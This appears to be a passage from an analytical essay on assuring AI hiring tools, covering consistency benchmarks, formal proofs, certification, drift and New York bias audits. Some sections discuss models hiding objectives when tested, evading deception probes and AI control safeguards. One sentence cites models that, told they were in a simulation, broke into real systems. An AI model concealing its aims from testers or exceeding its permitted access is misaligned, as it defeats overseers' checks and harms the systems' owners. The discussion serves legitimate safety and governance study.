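Developers usually report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A system with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try has only an 88.5% chance of being right four times in a row (0.97⁴). An employer that wants the tool to treat similar applicants alike should care about the chance of being right repeatedly.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models from leading developers could succeed at least once and whether they succeeded every time. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with several tries they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average fell to 85.8%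 when they had to answer every version in a family correctly on repeated tries. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for a tool that reads plain text. But the benchmark does show that a high average can hide considerable inconsistency, even on easy questions.

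How the errors are spread also matters to applicants. A 3% error rate could mean that the tool misreads everyone occasionally, or that it misreads the same 3% of people every time. If many employers used the tool, it could keep rejecting those people, as pymetrics' models rejected some applicants for every job they tried.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every case at once. Someone describes the program in a mathematical language and writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then prove that the description meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

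One part of the hiring tool sorts applicants by score. Its specification must require each applicant in the output to have a score at least as high as the next one's, and the output to contain exactly the same applicants as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, as would one that dropped every third applicant and sorted the rest. A proof that the program meets both conditions covers every possible list, including those no tester would think to try.

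Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. AI has changed this quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

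The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude worked from specifications based on the existing tests, as the Russian news site OpenNET describes in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test can establish that the inputs tried so far caused no crash, while the corresponding proof establishes that no input under 64 megabytes will cause one. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

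According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specific ways into the libraries and assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most servers use a different type, x86, which is harder to model. Eight days after that article, however, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a whole program running on x86. The two companies believe it is the first public proof of its kind.

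A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for the format. This was possible because someone had already written down what correct zlib output is.

Proofs also depend on things outside them. Keles lists the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, and a mistake in any of these can undermine the result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the program relies on when it runs.

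The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical object, but no proof can guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that is a physical process. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point for engineers. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and we can never be entirely certain that the description matches reality. Bridge builders can allow for this by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no obvious equivalent.

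A good proof still leaves uncertainty about chips, models and definitions, which many people use and can check, whereas testing leaves uncertainty about every input nobody tried. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was still empty. The results of 2026 make it hard to call that set empty, at least for narrow properties such as not crashing.

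### Why nobody can prove that the tool is fair

The provider could use proofs for much of the software around its model. It could prove that the software deletes the name and photograph from every CV before passing it to the model, logs every ranking, and never loses an application. The first proof would establish that the name can't affect the score, however complicated the model is, because the model never receives the name.

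A model that never sees a name can still give women lower scores for their career breaks. To prove that such a model is fair, someone would first have to specify what fairness means, which requires choosing one of the competing readings.

Even then, two problems would remain. Any measure that compares women with men as groups depends on who applies, and nobody can specify next year's applicants mathematically in advance. Most such measures also depend on who is suitable, which can't be determined from the text of a CV alone. The provider could prove that the gap is under five points for a fixed list of applicants with fixed grades, but it could find that out by counting.

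"Harmless" is no easier to specify. The same explanation of how a poison works can help a nurse or a murderer, so the harm depends on what the reader does with it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues more generally that a proof needs fully specified rules, and that no complete set of such rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology, let alone for people. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define the engine's job precisely, but they have no formula for a good seat, and he thinks the parts of a program closest to its users are mostly like the seat.

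Size is another obstacle. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that even a small language model has a few billion internal numbers, far too many for proof tools to handle usefully. That obstacle may shrink, since proofs have quickly become easier to produce, but the lack of a specification won't go away in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, already see the bottleneck moving from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the hiring tool example supports their view.

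### Hidden objectives and the audit gap

Some rules for the most advanced AI call for assurance about properties even harder to test than fairness, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but doesn't reveal, for instance because its training rewarded something other than what its developers intended. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs can't establish that it has no hidden objectives.

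A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that never had that objective, so testers can't use the results to distinguish them. This matters in practice because models can sometimes tell whether they are being tested.

How much clean test results prove depends on how well a model conceals a hidden objective. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If the objective would never show in the model's outputs, the assessor should still think 10% after a million clean tests. If it would show in one test out of 1,000 on average, then 1,000 clean tests should bring the figure down to about 4%, and 5,000 should bring it below 0.1%. But the assessor doesn't know this rate and can't learn it from a model that has passed every test. It is therefore fair to say that the assessor "cannot verify" the absence of a hidden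 objective, though clean tests can still be evidence against one.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. The first three columns below show their four types of claim, and the last column adds a qualification to each.

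| Claim | Are output tests enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within a limit | Yes | No | Only if the tests resemble use and there are enough of them |
| The model has a certain ability | Yes | No | One clear demonstration is enough |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes | Internal evidence may not be enough either |
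| The model does not deceive | No | Yes | The same, and people must first agree on what counts as deception |

The table has no row for claims that a model lacks an ability, such as a developer's claim that its model can't help with a biological attack. Seth and Sankarapu treat "narrow capability bounds" as testable and "bounded catastrophic capability" as not, but they don't say where one ends and the other begins. Careful testers can make a claim of absence quite convincing by retraining the model and trying hard to draw the ability out. But failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, so the claim needs a more cautious answer than the "yes" in the second row.

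They then examine how far these problems affect 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compare the model access required to produce the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators routinely get, and call any shortfall the audit gap. They rate an instrument green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't currently have on any scale.

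Their full table contains 16 amber entries, three red ones and one unrated UN resolution. The remaining entry, Singapore's AI Verify, is part green and part amber. It does best because it mostly covers properties that output tests can show, such as robustness to specified changes. The red entries are the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment, California's SB-53 and an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

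The count deserves less weight than the argument behind it. The paper's text mentions four red entries, but its table has three. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the laws or official texts, and of those four, only SB-53 is red. They also write that SB-53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The colours are also inconsistent. SB-53 gets a red rating and South Korea's AI Basic Act an amber one, yet the table records that both presuppose the same access, to outputs and documents. SB-53's red rating comes from a further judgement about what the law implies. The law requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu reason that such a report means little unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives. That view is reasonable, but it isn't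 a legal demand to prove that there are none. They acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement and that others may disagree about borderline cases.

Seth and Sankarapu's practical advice still holds despite these problems. They want lawmakers to say what output tests can establish, and to set different standards of evidence for claims that a behavior stays within a limit and claims that it is absent. A regulator could do this immediately at almost no cost. It would also help with the hiring tool, whose provider should not be able to present a measured gap of three points as evidence that the tool does not discriminate.

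Instead of trying to prove that a model has no hidden objective, developers can limit what a bad model could do, an approach researchers call AI control. They design the surrounding safeguards so that the risk stays acceptable even if the model has a hidden objective. For the hiring tool, interviewing a random tenth of the rejected applicants would be a similar safeguard. Seth and Sankarapu reply that legal questions are often about the model, while control concerns the safeguards. For many decisions, whether the safeguards are adequate seems to be the better question. But the safeguards then need testing too, and for the most capable models the testers have to assume an opponent is looking for ways around them.

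### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can see inside a model have more evidence to work with. The most practical current tool is the linear probe, a simple version of the second program that could check a chatbot for political flattery. Researchers train the probe to tell honest answers from deceptive ones using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

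That is impressive, but even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alarms will be false when deception is rare. Suppose 100 answers out of a million are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. An assessor could use the probe to choose answers for closer inspection, but not to establish that a model is deceptive.

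In a second experiment, teams played a blind game to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internals, did much better than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in both their data and their tools, this comparison can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does through activation patching, in which they replace some of the activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. This is hard in large models because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This overlap is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders,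 a popular method for separating the concepts, have done worse than plain linear probes on some practical tasks, and in one study no better than random baselines. Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, while Anthropic continues to publish work on using model internals for audits.

It is also hard to show from internal evidence that a model is not deceptive. A probe that finds nothing has found no sign of the kind of deception it was trained to detect, but the model may deceive in some other way. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or not, so that the probe misses its deception. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together: a probe, a patching result, and a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety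 training and not before.

They propose a pilot in which an outside verifier would try to reproduce all three inside a secure computing environment, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think parts of this are possible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. The pilot would be worth running, though it would test claims about behaviour, of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help make a bioweapon. It could show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would not establish that any model lacks a hidden objective, which was the problem they started from.

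Even an audit at the highest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would not guarantee that a developer's claims about a model are correct, because the developer can be honest and still be mistaken.

The hiring tool's provider could rank applicants with a short formula that adds points for, say, relevant experience and qualifications, an option that developers of general-purpose models mostly lack. Anyone could read the whole formula and confirm that it gives no points for sex, although experience could still act as a proxy for sex. A large language model might rank applicants more accurately, and the provider would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies giving up a formula that others can check completely.

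### Planting objectives to see who finds them

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models. They would do the same if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed output tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

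Researchers could test both directly. They might train 60 models, plant a different hidden objective in each of 30, and leave the rest clean. Some teams of assessors would see only the models' outputs, and others would also see their internals. All teams would get the same time and the same information about the training data, which would avoid the flaw in the earlier game. None would know how many models were clean. If the teams that saw only outputs found as many hidden objectives as the others, with no more false positives, Seth and Sankarapu would be wrong about the most important row of their table. Much of the groundwork exists, since AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

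The rule of three applies to the assessors as well. A team that found all 30 planted objectives could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 such models without a miss. The result also applies to objectives that arise by accident only if the planted ones resemble them, and nobody knows whether they do. Researchers could get some idea by planting objectives in several different ways and checking whether teams that had practised on one kind could find the others.

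## Does a certificate still hold for the system in use?

The hiring tool's provider can already get a certificate to show employers for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not how the tool ranks applicants, but an employer who sees it may assume that an outsider has found the tool fair. Even a certificate for the tool itself could be out of date if the provider has updated the tool since the assessment.

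### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

According to ISO, the standard sets requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an "AI management system" in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. For the hiring tool's provider, this could mean a policy on fairness, a method for assessing risks to applicants, a procedure for testing each new version, and named people responsible for all of these.

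A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the certifiers since 2025. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces many of them in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In the first stage of the audit, the auditors read the company's documents to understand how it has designed its management system. In the second, they interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records to check whether the management system works and whether the company follows its own policies. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a recertification audit in the third year.

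The auditors would probably read some of the provider's bias test reports, but they don't have to run any CVs through the tool themselves. They may not see the source code or training data either. If the provider wants to keep those confidential, the certifier decides whether it can audit the provider adequately without them, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't.

The standard also sets no limit for the gap between women and men. If the provider's own policy allowed a gap of 15 percentage points, a tool with a gap of 12 would comply with that policy. An auditor could question whether the policy addresses the risks the provider has identified, but would have no official figure to compare it with.

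In its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), the American certifier UL Solutions states that certification doesn't guarantee any AI system's "safety, legality, or performance" and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise product labelling. The provider may advertise that it holds the certificate, as long as it doesn't imply that the certifier has approved the tool.

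### Who checks the certifiers

Some rules in the NABCB checklist address concerns of the independence view. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, and the people who did an audit can't decide on the certificate. Auditors need at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. But the provider still chooses and pays the certifier, agrees the audit dates in advance, and can object to a member of the audit team.

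Until 2027, audit team leaders can count experience of auditing information security in place of experience of auditing AI management. This is hard to avoid with such a new standard, but it means an employer can't assume that the person who led the provider's audit had audited AI management before.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching their auditors at work. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in the UK, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation, and another 12 organisations had applied. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes BSI as the first certifier UKAS accredited.

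Even when the certifier is accredited, only the provider is certain to have examined any rankings. The same is true of EN 18286, the EU's own quality management standard.

### The PIP breast implants

A product can depart far from its maker's approved procedures, as happened with the silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed a notified body's approval to sell the implants in the EU, and appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined.

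In 2010 the French authorities found that the breast implant maker PIP had been using industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), published by the certifier TÜV Rheinland, says that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically hid everything else. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV. TÜV also says the rules required it to verify procedures, not to test finished products.

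Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV that the company was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of TÜV.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It did have to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that the certifier's involvement is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides when patients can claim damages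 from the certifier.

A certifier that announces its visits and reads only what the company provides is unlikely to find the evidence that would trigger its duty.

French courts have been stricter. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) describes a ruling that TÜV should have investigated further because its side had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records. The German courts had started from the finding that TÜV never looked at business records. Further investigation might have shown TÜV that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women in February 2021 and rejected 6,205 because their documents didn't establish that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)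 reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay each successful claimant €3,000.

Accounts of the next stage of the litigation differ. In May 2023, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that France's highest civil court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland reported that the same court had quashed the judgments of three appeal courts, wholly or in part, and sent the case to another court in Lyon. Both accounts can be right, since a court can confirm the central point of a judgment and overturn other parts. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024, which held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections that were unannounced or prompted by the facts.

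CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* concludes that a certifier can't necessarily blame the manufacturer's fraud if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. The women who received PIP's breast implants had no contract with TÜV, so a clause like UL's cap on liability may not protect a certifier from everyone a product harms.

According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the case also heavily influenced the reform of EU medical-device law. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits (text reproduced by Lexaris), but the recommendation created no new obligations. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the stronger controls to take several years to have an effect.

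A certifier could easily check the hiring tool without telling the provider, by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting its own CVs to the version that employers are using that day.

### How the tool moves away from the version assessed

Suppose an outside body has tested version 3 of the hiring tool on suitable CVs and found a gap of three points. Several kinds of change could make that result obsolete, including some that don't involve the provider.

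| What changes | Example | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider releases version 3.1, or another company updates the language model the tool is built on. | Nobody has tested the new combination. |
| The data | The provider retrains the tool on recruiters' recent choices. | If recruiters mostly followed the ranking, the tool learns from its own mistakes. |
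| The applicants | The employer runs a campaign for people returning to work. | The test CVs included few career breaks. |
| Connected tools | The employer links the tool to its email system, which automatically rejects the bottom half. | Recruiters can no longer rescue a good applicant ranked low. |
| The deployer's settings | The employer shortlists far fewer people than in the test. | The ranking may treat women and men differently near the top. |

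The campaign for returners can change the result even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the gap between qualified women and men is two points among applicants with unbroken careers and 12 points among those with career breaks. In the test, a tenth of the qualified applicants of each sex had a break, so the overall gap was 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or three points. If the campaign raises that share to four-tenths, the gap becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12, or six points, which exceeds the five-point limit.

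The employer's settings can also change what the limit means. In the provider's test, 27% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men reached the shortlist. For a very popular job, the employer might shortlist only 2% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men. The gap is four points, so the tool still meets the criterion, but a qualified man is three times as likely as a qualified woman to get an interview. A certificate that reports the gap should also state how long the shortlist was.

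### The AI Act's rules on changes and monitoring

Under EU rules, the provider must repeat the whole conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after every update. The amended text that Osborne Clarke published defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The provider can therefore retrain the tool each month without a new assessment, if its original assessment covers monthly retraining and explains how it will keep the gap below five points. This is sensible, because a company that had to redo all its paperwork for every correction might leave faults in place. But a provider could describe its future changes so broadly that hardly anything would count as unplanned.

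An employer that uses the tool for a purpose the provider never intended can also take on the provider's duties. For example, if it uses a ranking tool to choose which existing staff to dismiss, it can't rely on the original declaration. The intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions, so if a brochure recommends the tool for warehouse jobs, those jobs are part of the intended purpose.

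The returners' campaign wouldn't trigger a new assessment, because it changes who applies and not the system itself. The Act deals with such cases through post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to see whether it has to correct anything. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could count even if nobody is physically hurt.

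Someone has to notice the discrimination first, and a small employer may have too little data to do so. Suppose it sees 300 qualified women and 300 qualified men a year, and the tool shortlists 24% of the women and 30% of the men. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the employer couldn't distinguish a real problem from chance. With the same rates across 50 such employers, the provider could pool the data and get an interval of about 5 to 7 points. That is a good reason to make the provider responsible for monitoring. It must also check each employer separately, because pooled results can hide a serious problem at one of them.

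The tool's logs record rankings, not who was qualified, so the monitoring should also include interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants.

### Certificates that expire and tests that repeat

Most certificates have an expiry date to account for changes in what they certify. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), which apply to products, a certificate lapses automatically after three years. An expiry date suits a product that wears out gradually better than it suits the hiring tool, which a single update can change overnight.

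UL's terms for management systems also require the customer to notify UL Solutions before deploying any material change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, data, intended purpose, operating environment and major suppliers. UL then decides whether to reassess. If the customer fails to notify UL, the certificate is no longer valid. This is a better rule for software than a fixed date, but it depends on the customer to report its own changes.

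Others want repeated tests. In October 2026 AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as sending emails or making purchases. The partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 covers a service company's general controls, such as those for security, while AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents.

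AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, including some on unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in the material it reads. AIUC retests a certified agent every quarter, between annual audits. KPMG (2026) certified one named platform this way, after more than 900 technical tests.

Quarterly tests would reduce the average duration of a fault from six months with annual tests to six weeks, assuming an update introduces the fault at a random time and the next test catches it. For an employer with 20,000 applications a year, this would reduce the number of affected applications from about 10,000 to 2,500. The provider could do better still by rerunning a standard set of CVs before every release, although it would need to refresh the set to avoid tuning the tool to pass.

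More frequent tests won't fix some of the scheme's weaknesses. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an "agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data the assessment covers. If the hiring tool's provider certified an agent that only ranks CVs, an employer who let it send rejections would be using it in a way that nobody had assessed.

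The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that it would lose money if it certified agents that later caused expensive harm. This is a better incentive than an ordinary certifier has, but it works only for losses that the insurance covers. For example, a rejected applicant who never finds out what happened won't make a claim. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

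### What Waymo's record does and doesn't cover

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far better evidence of how its system performs in use than any seller of hiring tools. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

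On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it says there were no collisions or injuries. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

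The ban is consistent with the crash statistics. An average over 270 million miles mainly describes situations that the cars meet often. If they met a closed freeway once every million miles, the record would contain only 270 closures, and they could mishandle every one without changing the injury rate, as long as nobody got hurt. By the rule of three, even 270 closures without a mistake would only put the failure rate below about 1%. Waymo also kept changing its software during those miles, so they don't all describe the version now on the road.

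A wrong assumption about a system's surroundings can also undermine a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems.

California restricted the cars only where they had failed. Certificates could work the same way, so that a problem with career breaks would suspend the hiring tool for the returners' campaign but not for other vacancies. But the hiring tool's failures are harder to notice, because the highway patrol could see a car trying to drive around it, while nobody at the employer sees anything unusual when the tool ranks a good applicant 900th.

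### The case for certifying the process

If tools change this quickly, it may make more sense to certify the company than the product. An employer can't learn from a bias test of version 3 whether the provider will test version 4, whether complaints reach someone who can act on them, or whether anyone has the authority to withdraw a bad release. The provider's practices in these areas are likely to outlast any one version. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could learn from the release log that the provider skipped its bias test twice before a deadline, which no test of the current version would show.

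NABCB also requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that went wrong. A product test may reveal a seven-point gap, but the provider will probably produce another if nobody finds out why the first one got through.

The PIP case supports this argument. The French courts criticized TÜV for failing to compare how much gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. This records check would have exposed the fraud, as would unannounced tests of implants from the production line. Testing implants that PIP had selected might not have, because the company could have sent in good ones.

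Process auditors should test the product itself for at least one of their samples. When they audit the hiring tool's provider, they could pick a release from the log at random, rerun its bias test and compare the result with the provider's report. They would then know whether the procedure works, as well as whether staff follow it.

### Retesting the same tools every month

Nobody knows how long a hiring tool that passes a test will keep passing. Researchers could find out by taking 100 tools that had just met the five-point limit and retesting them monthly for two years through ordinary customer accounts. If 95 still met the limit after a year, annual certificates would be reasonable. If 20 had failed within three months, even AIUC's quarterly tests would be too infrequent.

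The researchers should also keep a working copy of each version originally assessed. If the current version fails on the original CVs, an update caused the failure. If the old version fails on CVs from recent applicants, the applicants have changed. The two causes need different remedies, because a provider can test an update before releasing it but can only discover a change in who applies by monitoring.

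To test whether certifying a company helps, researchers could recruit 100 uncertified providers and hold a lottery, paying for ISO/IEC 42001 certification for 50 of them immediately and for the others two years later. Simply comparing existing certified providers with the rest would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. With groups this small, the study would detect only large differences. If the certified providers' tools failed as often as the others' and their faults lasted as long, an employer could learn very little about a tool from its provider's certificate. If the certified providers' tools had just as many faults but the providers corrected them much sooner, the argument for certifying processes would be right, and employers should ask a certified provider how quickly it fixed its last fault.

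## Does assurance change what decision-makers do?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it has the longest record of what happens after auditors report. That record is discouraging, but it proves less than critics sometimes suggest.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides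 each share by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The median is a poor guide to a tool that selects only a few people. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and 48% of the women and 52% of the men score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it could still interview 2% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of 0.25.

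The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.4 could post the figure and keep using the tool unchanged, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The law puts no duties on the provider.

In practice the employer decides whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the hiring tool's ranking 30% of the weight, and an interview and a work test 35% each, would be exempt, while another employer using the same version of the tool could be covered. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that vendors had lobbied for narrow definitions, and that civil society groups had warned that employers would use the wording to declare themselves exempt.

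### Why few published audits need not mean few audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search for audits by 155 Cornell University students between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The students searched as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers they covered, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

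The data don't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published report were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report where nobody would find it, sent its notices by email, or had an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell a lawful employer from an unlawful one. Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

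Some employers seem to have withheld audits. In interviews for Groves and colleagues' study, several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reasons are unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool.

An employer can have a good financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be evidence against the employer in such a case, so the employers whose tools most need attention have the strongest financial reason not to publish.

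### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the reports they collected. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, with two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later figure still shows that many employers publish unfavorable results, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

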